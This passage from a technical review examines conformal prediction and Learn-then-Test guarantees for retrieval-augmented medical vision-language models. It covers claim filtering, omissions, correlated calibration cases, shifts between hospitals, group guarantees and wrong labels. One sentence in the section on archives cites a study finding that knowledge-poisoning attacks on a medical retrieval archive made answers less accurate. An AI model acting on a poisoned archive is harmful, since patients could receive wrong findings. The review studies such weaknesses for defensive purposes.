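Neither ConfLVLM nor IntroConformal gave the model retrieved reports, and the evidence on filtering with retrieval comes from text-only systems. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) is the most thorough study. It tested biographies, competition mathematics and questions from a search engine, and always gave the language model a reference text sufficient for the answer. This setting is favourable because a real retriever often returns less useful text.

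Strict limits still produced many empty answers. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as factual under the usual measure. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that keep at least one claim, the accuracy of those answers alone, and whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question. This last measure matters because a filter can keep true but trivial claims and remove the one the user needed.

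They then broke the assumption that calibration cases resemble future ones. They compared a calibration set of 50 examples written by GPT-4 with one of 50 questions answered by the model being tested. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics and at strict limits. Some scores met the target for one model by removing most true claims, but behaved differently for other models.

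In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as they replaced more claims, because a single false claim makes an answer incorrect. If a filter keeps four claims per answer and cannot tell the false claims from the true ones, replacing a quarter of the true claims leaves at most $0.75^4$, or 32%, of answers free of errors.

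Adding false claims to the calibration answers helped only if there were enough of them. When false claims replaced 25% of the true claims in the test answers, calibrating on answers with 10% replaced still missed the target by a wide margin. Calibrating on answers with 25% replaced met the target, but far fewer answers kept any claims. A hospital would not know the right proportion in advance.

For text, a small model that checks whether the reference supports each claim did as well as much larger language models. By the paper's estimates, one pass of it needs about 3% of the computation of a pass of gpt-oss-20b. In radiology, this kind of score could be harmful because a false finding copied from another patient's report would have perfect support in the retrieved text and get a high score. If the labels came from the patient's own radiologist, calibration would raise the threshold, and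 the filter would remove many true claims as well. The score has to measure how well the claim fits the patient's image.

### Searching more than once

Some systems search several times before they answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, September 2026) studied systems that rewrite the search query after each round. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, October 2026) studied agentic retrieval, in which the model decides whether to search again. In both papers, the system can search up to three times, and a claim scores highly if a retrieved document resembles both the claim and the query.

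The table shows results at a 95% target on three sets of general-knowledge questions. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that kept at least one claim and, in brackets, the percentage of those answers whose remaining claims were all supported.

| System | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 (90.8) | 31.9 (92.6) | 51.4 (93.8) |
| Multi-hop, GPT-4o-mini | 10.8 (78.5) | 9.7 (71.7) | 48.4 (95.1) |
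| Agentic, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7 (93.3) | 21.0 (91.5) | 60.2 (94.6) |
| Agentic, GPT-6 Luna | 36.5 (95.2) | 17.2 (89.1) | 51.2 (95.6) |

If empty answers count as successes, all the multi-hop systems succeed between 95.8% and 97.2% of the time, mostly because of how the method sets its threshold. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 questions, and at a 95% target the formula selects the highest of the 30 thresholds. A new question's threshold is at or below that maximum with probability 30/31, or 96.8%, regardless of answer quality. The exchangeability condition held by design because they repeatedly split the same 60 questions at random into calibration and test halves.

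The figures for non-empty answers are more informative. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the filter emptied nine answers in ten, and only 71.7% of the rest were fully supported, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data. Pooling the answers from all the divisions gives about 63%, because divisions with very few non-empty answers then count for less.

The problem persisted with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. Without filtering, 65.3% of its agentic answers to Natural Questions were fully supported. Filtering left only about one in six answers non-empty, and 89.1% of those were fully supported. The small calibration set is partly responsible, since one high-scoring false claim or one wrong label can set the threshold for every later answer. The same language model wrote and labelled the claims, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

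### Why filtering cannot restore a missing finding

A filter can only keep or remove claims that are already in the draft, so it cannot add a missing finding. Suppose a patient has a nodule, and the draft states only that the heart is normal and that there is no effusion. Both claims are true, so the draft has a loss of zero before and after filtering, even though it omits the nodule. ConfLVLM also assigns zero loss to an empty report, and Li and colleagues state that they do not address omissions.

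Checking the draft's two claims more carefully would not reveal a missing finding, because every check would give the same result for another patient with a normal heart, no effusion and no nodule. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this point about lists in general, where a reviewer can challenge a wrong item but has nothing to check when an item is missing.

Filtering can also create omissions. In the example above, it removed the true statement that the lungs were clear. Removing a false statement may also be risky. If a draft wrongly states that there is no pneumothorax, deleting the sentence leaves a report that does not mention pneumothorax, and a reader could assume there is none.

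Other ways of reducing false findings have a similar drawback. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) combined the outputs of six models on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays. This reduced invented findings by up to 84.8% but increased omissions.

*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) sets the threshold to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the filter keeps every true claim the model generated. As a result, the filter also keeps some false claims. The guarantee does not cover findings that the model never mentioned.

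A hospital could include omissions in the loss by comparing the calibration drafts with the radiologists' reports. It could then use Learn-then-Test to look for a threshold that limits both false claims and omissions. But filtering cannot reduce omissions, so no threshold can meet the limit if the unfiltered drafts already omit too many findings.

To find omissions, a system needs a source of possible findings other than the draft. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has one, the original text, because it checks summaries of medical text. One task is to summarize the findings section of a MIMIC-CXR report into its impression, the short conclusion. CARE marks doubtful sentences in the summary and separately marks important sentences in the source that the summary seems to have left out. It deletes nothing, so a wrong flag takes some of the reader's time but does not remove a true statement.

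CARE uses different guarantees for false sentences and omissions. It limits the chance, averaged over calibration sets, that a summary contains an unflagged false sentence. For omissions, it uses Learn-then-Test to limit the average share it fails to mark, with 95% confidence. Both limits were 15%. On MIMIC-CXR, CARE flagged 24.4% of the summary sentences and caught 82.9% of the false ones. It also marked 26.4% of the source sentences and caught 90.4% of the omissions. GPT-5 supplied the labels for these figures.

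Checking separately for omissions and invented statements seems sensible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a language-model judge designed to find omissions in clinical notes. When it compared a note containing an invented statement with a clean copy, it gave the faulty note the lower score only 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

CARE's approach to omissions does not transfer directly to reports drafted from an image, because an image has no sentences to mark. Retrieved reports could suggest findings to look for, but Idoko and colleagues found that they miss many of the patient's true findings and add false ones. A separate X-ray classifier could provide a list of conditions instead, though it would miss any condition it was not trained to recognise.

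## What the guarantees assume about the data

The bounds on retrieved reports, confidence thresholds and claim filters all depend on how the hospital obtained its calibration cases. Learn-then-Test requires independent cases, and conformal prediction requires exchangeable ones. Both methods require the cases to come from the same population as future patients. Even when these conditions hold, the bounds limit only an average over that population.

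### Several questions about one image

RULE's test questions are not independent, because each image has four to six of them on average. The calibration questions presumably have the same structure, though Xia and colleagues do not report how many they used. Answers about the same image tend to be right or wrong together, since a poor exposure or a misleading retrieved report affects all of them.

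If each image has $m$ questions, and the errors in two answers about the same image have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ answers carry about as much information about the error rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. IU-Xray has 2,573 questions on 589 images, or about 4.4 per image. With a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is about 2.01, so 2,573 answers are worth about 1,280 independent ones. The value 0.3 is only an illustration, because Xia and colleagues do not report the correlation. The table shows how much the result depends on it.

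| Dataset | Questions | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 | Worth, if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 2,573 | 1,920 | 1,280 | 850 |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 4,285 | 2,850 | 1,710 | 1,070 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 3,470 | 2,490 | 1,590 | 1,030 |

A test that ignores the correlation accepts unsafe settings too often. Suppose a value of $k$ has a true error rate exactly at the limit, and the hospital uses an exact binomial test that should accept it 10% of the time. With IU-Xray's structure and a correlation of 0.3, the test would accept it about 18% of the time. The unnecessary factor $e$ in RULE's p-value happens to bring the rate back to about 10%. With five candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the factor is no longer enough, and each candidate with an error rate at the limit would pass about 4% of the time instead of 2%.

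The same mistake is common in other evaluations of language models. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, cites Miller's (2024) finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item. If every image in RULE's IU-Xray test set had the same number of questions, the standard error could grow by a factor of at most about 2.1, the square root of 4.4.

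Correlation between questions about the same image reduces the information in a medical benchmark, and the loss is greater when there are more questions per image. SLAKE has 11.6 questions per image and PATH-VQA has 7.1. If the correlation were 0.3, SLAKE's 2,094 questions would provide about as much information as 500 independent ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that certified coverage fell from 26.9% to 6.0% when they stopped treating five models' answers to the same question as independent.

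### Testing the average error per image

A valid remedy is to treat each image, or each patient, as one case. If the model gets $e_i$ of the $m_i$ questions about image $i$ wrong, the loss for that image is

$$L_i = \frac{e_i}{m_i}$$

Losses for different patients' images are independent, so the hospital can apply Learn-then-Test to them, where $n$ is now the number of images. Because these losses are fractions, the exact binomial test is no longer valid, and the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula must include the factor $e$.

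Treating each image's average loss as one observation makes the test moderately stricter. Suppose a hospital has a calibration set the size of RULE's IU-Xray test set and tests five values of $k$ with α = 0.20, δ = 0.10 and a Bonferroni correction. It accepts observed error rates up to 18.1% if it wrongly treats the 2,573 answers as independent, and up to 16.0% if it uses the 589 image averages. The Hoeffding–Bentkus formula is conservative here because it allows for the worst case, in which the answers about an image are either all right or all wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use a betting confidence bound for their question averages. This kind of bound adapts to the actual spread of the losses and would usually allow somewhat higher rates.

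Changing the unit also means that the hospital now bounds the average share of wrong answers per image, which can differ from the share of wrong answers overall. Suppose half the images have two questions each and the model answers all of them correctly, while the other half have eight questions each and the model gets four wrong on each image. The average error per image is 25%, but 40% of all answers are wrong. This pattern is plausible because a report with many findings yields more questions and probably describes a harder scan.

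A hospital that cares about the share of all answers can still test it with images as the unit. The overall error rate is at most α exactly when

$$E[e_i - \alpha m_i] \le 0$$

so the hospital can use $e_i - \alpha m_i$ as the loss. It has to fix a maximum number of questions per image in advance, because the test needs a loss with known limits.

A simpler option is to draw one question at random for each image. The survey *Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this "subsampling once" and also describes a version that repeats the draw and combines the p-values. For IU-Xray, a single draw would discard 1,984 answers and leave 589 independent right-or-wrong answers, which the exact binomial test can handle. This method also bounds the average error per image.

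### A different hospital, scanner or archive

A certificate obtained at one hospital may be false at another even if the model has the same error rate on each kind of scan at both. Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans are easy, with an error rate of 8%, and 10% are difficult, with an error rate of 50%. The average error rate is 12.2%, so with enough cases the hospital could certify a limit of 15%. The average would be 16.4% at a hospital where 20% of scans are difficult and 20.6% where 30% are, both above the limit.

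If the hospitals differ only in their mix of patients, and the second hospital knows its own mix, it can reweight the calibration cases. To go from 10% difficult scans to 20%, it would count each difficult scan twice and each of the remaining scans 0.89 times. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, so 1,000 weighted calibration cases would be about as informative as 900 unweighted ones. For a hospital with 30% difficult scans, they would be about as informative as 690.

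A new scanner is harder to correct for because it changes the images. The model may misread scans it used to read correctly, and the retriever may return different reports. Reweighting old cases cannot reveal either effect, so the hospital needs labelled cases from the new scanner.

The archive of reports is also part of the certified system. When a hospital adds or removes reports, the same $k$ can put different text in the prompt, and the error rate may rise or fall. The hospital can either freeze the archive between certifications or recertify after each update. It should also check whether the archive contains earlier reports about the calibration patients but none about future patients, because retrieval would then look more helpful during calibration than it will be in use. Deliberate tampering also breaks the assumption that the archive is unchanged since calibration. *Knowledge Poisoning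 Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that such tampering made models' answers less accurate. Preference tuning changes the model, so it also calls for a new calibration.

Tests on medical images show that these conditions can fail even within public datasets. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues applied standard conformal prediction to image classifiers on nine datasets, without reusing labels to adapt the model. It still missed its exact target on some of them, including those for grading prostate cancer and eye damage caused by severe short-sightedness. They offer three explanations. The test patients were different people from the calibration patients, the calibration set had equal numbers of each class while the test set did not, and the calibration set was small, with at most 16 images per class. Any hospital would also apply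 the method to new patients, but this does no harm if both groups are random draws from the same population.

### Borrowing cases from other hospitals

A hospital with few labelled cases can use cases from other hospitals if it treats each hospital as a group. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) presents a conformal method for grouped data, which assumes that the groups are exchangeable and that the cases within each group are too. Ordinary conformal prediction may fail on such data because cases from the same group resemble one another.

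With $K$ calibration hospitals, the method gives each a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among its cases, so large and small hospitals count equally. The new hospital gets the remaining weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinitely high. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. For a claim filter, a new case's own threshold would lie at or below this value with probability at least 1 − α.

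This requires many hospitals. At α = 0.10, the method needs at least nine to give a finite threshold. With fewer, a claim filter would remove every claim. With ten hospitals, the threshold is at the 99th percentile of the weighted scores rather than the 90th, so the filter would remove far more claims than necessary.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a new group that has already collected a few cases. It uses half of these cases to adapt the score to local conditions and adds the rest to the calibration set. Because the new group's final size is unknown, the method uses the size of a randomly chosen reference group instead, which makes the groups comparable again. The paper tests the method on simulated data and on incomes from a US census survey. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi,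 Gupta and colleagues, 2024) also uses limited information from a new environment to make predictions more precise, and evaluates its method on neurochemical sensing and species classification.

The guarantees of both the original method and its extension hold on average over hospitals, so the error rate at a particular hospital may be higher. Both methods also assume that nothing known in advance distinguishes the new hospital from the others, so the guarantees do not cover a rural clinic that borrows data only from university hospitals.

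Learn-then-Test can also use whole hospitals as its unit, but it would need an impractical number of them. To certify a 20% error limit for one value of $k$ when the average observed error is 15%, with δ = 0.10, the Hoeffding–Bentkus test would need more than 200 hospitals. A hospital could more easily obtain a few hundred labelled cases of its own, and the resulting guarantee would apply to that hospital.

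### C-RAG and limited shifts

*C-RAG* handles a change of population in another way, by raising the bound enough to cover it. Kang and colleagues start from a bound for a text-only language model that holds when the population stays the same. They fix a configuration, such as the number of retrieved examples, measure its average risk $\hat R$ on the calibration set, and turn the Hoeffding–Bentkus test into an upper bound on the risk. A hospital can do the same for each value of $k$. For 75 wrong answers in 500 and δ = 0.10, the bound is 18.1%.

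This bound requires independent cases from one population and a risk between 0 and 1. Kang and colleagues write it as a limit on the risk of a single output, but the calculation limits the average risk. When answers are scored as right or wrong, each one's risk is either 0 or 1, so a bound of 18.1% on a single output would mean that the answer was correct.

In their experiments, Kang and colleagues defined the risk as one minus ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference text. A report that says "effusion" where the reference says "no effusion" would still match it closely, so this risk does not measure factual errors. When the system generated several answers, they counted only the best one, which a user without the reference could not identify.

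To allow for a shift, they assume that the new population lies within a known Hellinger distance $d$ of the old one. This distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no overlap. If the populations differ only in the share of difficult scans, which is $p$ in one and $q$ in the other, the distance follows from

$$d^2 = 1 - \sqrt{pq} - \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$$

Going from 10% difficult scans to 20% gives a distance of about 0.10. Going from 10% to 30% gives 0.18.

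The method then replaces $\hat R$ with an estimate of the worst average risk within that distance:

$$\hat R + d^2(2-d^2)(1-\hat R) + 2d(1-d^2)\sqrt{2-d^2}\,\sqrt{\hat V} + \text{sampling terms}$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the risk in the calibration set. The sampling terms shrink as the calibration set grows. The derivation uses only the observed losses, so a hospital could apply it to a medical vision-language model.

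The allowance raises the bound substantially. For a system with a 12.2% error rate, the worst-case average is 17.3% at a distance of 0.05, 23.1% at 0.10 and 36.7% at 0.20, before the sampling terms are added. In the example with two kinds of scan, a distance of 0.10 raised the true average to only 16.4%. The bound is higher because it also covers worse changes, including one where the extra cases are exactly those the model gets wrong.

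The hospital must also know $d$, but it cannot tell from calibration data alone how future patients will differ. Kang and colleagues knew $d$ because they created the shifted test sets by reweighting samples. The bounds held on these sets and stayed informative up to a distance of about 0.2. A hospital could compare old and new images without labels, but this comparison would miss changes in how the images relate to the correct answers. Kang and colleagues also point out that users' questions arrive over time, so collecting representative calibration cases may require sampling from live use.

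### When retrieval provably lowers the bound

Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval lowers the bound with probability at least $1 - p_t - p_r$. The term $p_t$ depends on the language model and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The term $p_r$ depends on the retriever and shrinks with more retrieved examples and a larger archive. The proof requires several conditions:

- The language model has a single attention layer, treats each retrieved example as one token, and predicts better than chance without retrieval.
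- It pays at least a minimum amount of attention to examples with the same meaning as the question, and the number of retrieved examples is large enough relative to that minimum.
- The retriever separates such examples from others better than chance, with little variation in how well it does so.
- The archive is large enough to contain several examples of even the rarest correct output.

Even with an extremely large archive, the guarantee is weak for small $k$. The retriever's term is then $25/(16k)$, which is 31% for five retrieved examples and about 10% for 15. With a single example, the term exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

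The same result holds for limited shifts, but with a larger $p_r$ and stricter requirements for the retriever. In radiology, the conditions are hard to meet even without a shift. The experiments in *C-RAG* retrieved from more than six million documents, while RULE trained its retrievers on between 1,035 and 7,000 image–report pairs. A report about a similar-looking patient also often has different findings. A hospital can avoid relying on the theorem by including $k = 0$ among its candidates and comparing the bounds computed from its own calibration cases.

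### Guarantees for groups of patients

In the earlier example, the error rate averaged 12.2% but was 50% on one scan in ten. Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each patient, but Lee and colleagues cite proofs that no method can usefully provide this for continuous features, such as image vectors, without further assumptions. The hospital therefore has to choose a limited number of groups in advance, such as age bands, scanners or diseases, and collect calibration cases from each.

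It can then compute a p-value for each group and accept a setting only if the largest p-value is low enough. As when testing two limits at once, it does not have to divide δ among the groups.

If the error rate is at most α in every group, it is at most α for any mixture of those groups, so the guarantee still holds when the patient mix changes. The guarantee fails if the error rate within a group changes, as it might with a new scanner.

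Small groups are the main obstacle. A group of $n$ cases without a single error passes only if $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$. With $\delta = 0.10$, this requires 11 cases at a tolerance $\alpha$ of 20%, 22 at 10% and 45 at 5%. Real groups contain errors, so they need more cases. With an observed error of 15% and a tolerance of 20%, the exact binomial test needs about 130 images, each with one question. If the group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample would have to include about 2,600 images, so collecting extra cases from that group is more efficient. A larger sample would not help a group with a true error rate of 50%. The hospital would have to refer those scans to a radiologist or let the model answer only at a much higher confidence threshold.

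In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) tested a group guarantee on videos of gallbladder surgery. Before cutting, a surgeon has to expose certain structures clearly enough to avoid injuring the bile duct, and the system judges from the video whether the surgeon has done so. Three experts rated each video, and in some videos only one of them considered the exposure sufficient.

The standard method limited false confirmations to 10% on average, but on 300 test videos from 18 countries, it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%). Xiang and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to choose a single threshold that limited false confirmations overall, among disputed videos, and within groups defined by equipment vendor and country. This threshold wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 (5%). The 95% upper bound on that rate is 15%, so the test videos alone do not show that it is below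 10%.

During calibration, the method needs to know which videos are disputed. It doesn't need this information for new videos, because it applies the same threshold to all of them. This is useful for groups that a hospital cannot recognise when a scan arrives, such as patients with a rare disease. However, the protection reduced the share of properly exposed cases that the system confirmed in time from 35% to 10%.

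Researchers have also applied group guarantees to outlining structures in medical images. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) forms its groups from regions around the predicted outline.

No published guarantee of this kind seems to exist for a medical vision-language model that uses retrieved reports. Harvard-FairVLMed would be a good dataset to start with because it includes demographic groups. Xia and colleagues report only overall results on it and leave fairness to future research. Their test set has 713 images, so a group that makes up a tenth of it would have about 71. That is roughly half the number needed to certify that the error rate is below 20% when the observed rate is 15%.

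## How the definition of an error limits the guarantee

A certified bound limits the error rate only as measured by the calibration labels. If 5% of the labels for yes/no questions are wrong, a certified limit of 10% guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 15%. Even with correct labels, the bound can be misleading because most labelling schemes give trivial and dangerous mistakes the same weight.

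### How RULE made its labels

GPT-4 wrote and checked RULE's yes/no questions and answers using only the text of radiologists' reports. Xia and colleagues removed faulty questions by hand, along with questions about several images or the patient's history, but they do not describe a radiologist comparing the answers with the image.

A finding that the reporting radiologist overlooked can therefore become a wrong label. Suppose an X-ray shows a small nodule, but the report says the lungs are clear. GPT-4 could turn that sentence into the question "Is there any pulmonary nodule?" with the answer "No". A model would then be marked wrong for detecting the nodule and right for missing it. Findings that a report never mentions cause a similar problem in other label sets because, as *VisualCheXbert* (2021) notes, researchers usually count them as absent. The labels in ConfLVLM, which GPT-4o made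 by comparing claims with the radiologist's report, have the same weakness.

Retrieval could make these mistakes harder to notice. RULE's stored reports come from the same datasets as its labels, so they probably omit the same kinds of findings. If a model copies from these reports, its answers may match the labels more often than they match the images.

### How often reports and images disagree

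In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract labels for 12 findings from the reports of 1,000 chest X-ray studies. Three of 17 radiologists then viewed each image with the labels but without the report. In 619 studies, at least two of the three did not fully agree with the labels.

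One doubtful label was enough for a radiologist to withhold full agreement, and 70% of the studies had at least two labels, so the 62% figure is not the share of labels that were wrong. Some of the faults may also have come from the language models rather than the reports.

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, made the comparison without a language model. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and separately labelled the reports without seeing the images. Switching between the two sets of labels changed the image classifiers' ranking as well as their scores. For some conditions, the best classifier on one set of labels failed on the other. A hospital comparing values of $k$ could likewise choose a different $k$ depending on where its labels come from.

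Image labels are also an imperfect standard of truth. The radiologist who writes a report usually knows why the patient came in, while people who label images often do not. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), 194 of 1,000 chest X-ray studies had a report labelled abnormal although reviewers of the image found no abnormality. One cause was borderline heart enlargement, which a radiologist may report out of caution and an image labeller may ignore.

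### Serious and trivial errors

A pneumothorax is air around the lung, which can make the lung collapse. If a model misses one, RULE's error rate counts it as one error, the same as if the model invents a minor bone change.

Automatic metrics compare written reports in different ways. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording a draft shares with the radiologist's report, CheXbert F1 compares the two reports' CheXbert labels, and RadGraph F1 compares their anatomical terms and findings. RadCliQ combines several such measures to estimate how many errors radiologists would count.

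Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, instead trained a language model to compare the two reports, list the findings that match, and sort the errors into six types. It also judges whether each error is clinically significant. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

and it is zero if no findings match.

Suppose a radiologist reports a pneumothorax, an effusion and an enlarged heart. Draft A leaves out the pneumothorax. Draft B includes all three findings but adds an old rib fracture that the patient does not have. If GREEN's model counts only the first error as significant, the scores are:

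| | Draft A (misses pneumothorax) | Draft B (invents old fracture) |
|---|---|---|
| All CheXbert labels match | No | No |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Judging whether an error is significant is difficult. GREEN's model learned from GPT-4's annotations of 100,000 pairs of reports. On 200 other pairs, its count of significant errors differed from an individual radiologist's by 1.02 on average, while two radiologists differed from each other by 0.83.

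*RadMatch* (2026) describes a test in which a language model inserted errors, all meant to be significant, into body CT reports. Radiologists logged 1,582 errors in 600 readings but rated only 29% of them significant. They disagreed more about whether an error was significant than about whether it existed. A hospital that wants to bound only serious errors therefore has to write down in advance what counts as serious.

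### Radiologists' verdict on 970 generated reports

In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (November 2026) compared automatic metrics with the judgments of radiologists who could see the images. MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model, wrote ten reports without retrieval for each of 293 MIMIC-CXR patients. Two board-certified radiologists judged all ten reports for 97 of these patients, along with the original reports.

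The radiologists used the CLARITY criteria, which have 12 categories, such as pneumothorax, heart outline and bones. For each category, they marked whether it was relevant for the patient and whether the report was correct, incorrect or missing the finding. A report is admissible if every relevant category is correct. A missed pneumothorax would normally make a report inadmissible, but an invented bone change would not if the radiologist had marked the bones category as irrelevant.

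By these criteria, the radiologists judged 39.4% of the generated reports and 67 of the 97 original reports (69.1%) admissible. Original reports usually serve as the standard, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would make no errors by report-derived labels, yet these radiologists would reject 31% of its reports. Some rejections may reflect differences of opinion, and the study does not report how well its two readers agreed.

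Kontogeorgis and colleagues then averaged each metric and the radiologists' verdicts over each patient's ten reports and computed rank correlations between the metric averages and the verdict averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the patients had the same order by the metric as by the radiologists' verdicts.

| Metric | Correlation with radiologists | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
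| RadCliQ (version 1) | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| RaTEScore | 0.402 | 0.212 to 0.572 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

The result for CheXbert F1 is not significantly different from zero, which may be partly because of how the score is calculated. This version counts only conditions that a report describes as present, so if the original report has none, a single invented condition, however minor, reduces the draft's score to zero. A draft for a patient with many conditions can still score well when it misses an important one.

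GREEN did much better, probably because it also separates significant errors from insignificant ones. But the correlation shows only that GREEN can identify which patients' reports are better on average. Calibration requires labeling each individual report as acceptable or not, and Kontogeorgis and colleagues did not test GREEN for that purpose.

### Sets of candidate reports

A system can offer the radiologist several drafts instead of filtering a single draft, and guarantee that at least one of them is probably acceptable. Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested two methods of this kind.

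The first is CLM, which Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Conformal Language Modeling*. It samples one report after another, discards those that are too similar to earlier ones or to which the model assigns a low probability, and stops when the set's confidence score is high enough. Each of these three rules has a threshold, which Quach and colleagues choose with Learn-then-Test. They use part of the calibration data to put combinations of thresholds in a promising order and the rest for fixed-sequence testing. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of patients whose set contains no admissible report is then at most α. They counted a report as admissible only if all its CheXbert labels matched those of the radiologist's report.

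*Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) introduces the second, SCOPE-Gen. It samples reports up to a calibrated limit and can then filter the set for quality and variety. Conformal prediction sets the limit for each step, and the steps' guaranteed success probabilities multiply to give the overall guarantee. For example, three steps that each succeed 88.8% of the time keep an admissible report for about 70% of patients, since 0.888³ is about 0.70. The overall guarantee is an average over calibration sets and has no δ.

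SCOPE-Gen also needs fewer labels. During calibration, someone checks a patient's reports only until the first admissible one appears. On MIMIC-CXR this took about four checks per patient, compared with 20 for CLM. Kladny and colleagues designed the method for expert labelling, but their experiments used automatic labels.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated both methods on CheXbert labels from 196 patients and tested them on the 97 patients with radiologists' verdicts. Requiring every label to match exactly left too few admissible reports, so they accepted any report with a CheXbert F1 of at least 0.4. They used only the sampling step of SCOPE-Gen. The ranges cover two ways of scoring the sets.

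| Method | Target | Patients with an admissible report in the set | Average reports in the set (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE-Gen | 70% | 67–68% | 4.7–5.0 |
| CLM | 70% | 75–76% | 9.6–9.9 |
| SCOPE-Gen | 55% | 53–54% | 2.0–2.2 |
| CLM | 55% | 67–77% | 8.1–10.0 |

SCOPE-Gen's shortfall is small enough to be due to chance, since a share measured on 97 patients typically varies by almost five points. Calibration on CheXbert came surprisingly close to the target, given that CheXbert's scores were unrelated to the radiologists' verdicts. The F1 threshold probably explains this. In one version of SCOPE-Gen, every patient gets the same number of reports, and the threshold determines that number. A threshold of 0.4 gave five reports and 0.5 gave seven, while at 0.6 neither method could produce a set for the 70% target. A threshold that happened to give the right number of reports would reach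 the target even if the labels did not distinguish good reports from bad ones.

The results also show how much the ten reports for a patient resemble one another. If each report independently had a 39.4% chance of being admissible, five reports would include an admissible one for about 92% of patients, but they did so for only 67%. One version of CLM returned all ten reports, and these included an admissible one for 77% of patients, so no method that selects from these reports could have reached 80%.

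Calibration on the radiologists' own verdicts often failed. Kontogeorgis and colleagues randomly split the 97 patients into 77 for calibration and 20 for testing, and did this 100 times. The table shows how many of these runs produced a usable set.

| Method and score | 70% target | 55% target |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE-Gen, number of reports | 100 | 100 |
| SCOPE-Gen, best report so far | 31 | 100 |
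| CLM, number of reports | 6 | 48 |
| CLM, best report so far | 3 | 55 |

The one method that always worked at the 70% target needed 8.6 of the ten reports on average. The other three missed the target even in runs where calibration succeeded, producing an admissible report for only 62% to 65% of patients. Calibration probably succeeded when the draw put easier patients in the calibration set, which left the harder ones for testing.

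The study's 97 patients were those the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample, and all the reports came from one model and one dataset. A set of reports is also less useful than a single reliable one, because the radiologist still has to work out which draft is right.

### What a 10% bound means when some labels are wrong

For yes/no questions, each wrong label changes the score of one answer, so if a share $w$ of the labels is wrong, the true error rate can differ from the labelled one by at most $w$. RULE's lowest labelled error rate was about 12%, on IU-Xray. Xia and colleagues do not report how many labels are wrong, but if 5% were, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 17%.

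More precise information about the labels narrows this range. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe an automatic judge by two numbers. The false positive rate $\text{FPR}$ is the share of correct answers that it marks as wrong, and the true positive rate $\text{TPR}$ is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. A limit α on true errors then corresponds to a limit on labelled errors of

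$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

A hospital can also use the formula in reverse to find the true error rate behind a labelled rate of 10%.

| Correct answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked wrong | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 5% | 95% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 85% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 60% | 15.3% |
| 12% | 90% | Impossible: even a perfect model would have a labelled rate of 12% |

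The second row describes random labelling mistakes, which make the model look worse than it is and make the bound too strict. The fourth row describes labels that contain the same mistakes as the model's output, as when the report and the model both miss a nodule. With such labels, a system with a 15% error rate can pass a 10% limit.

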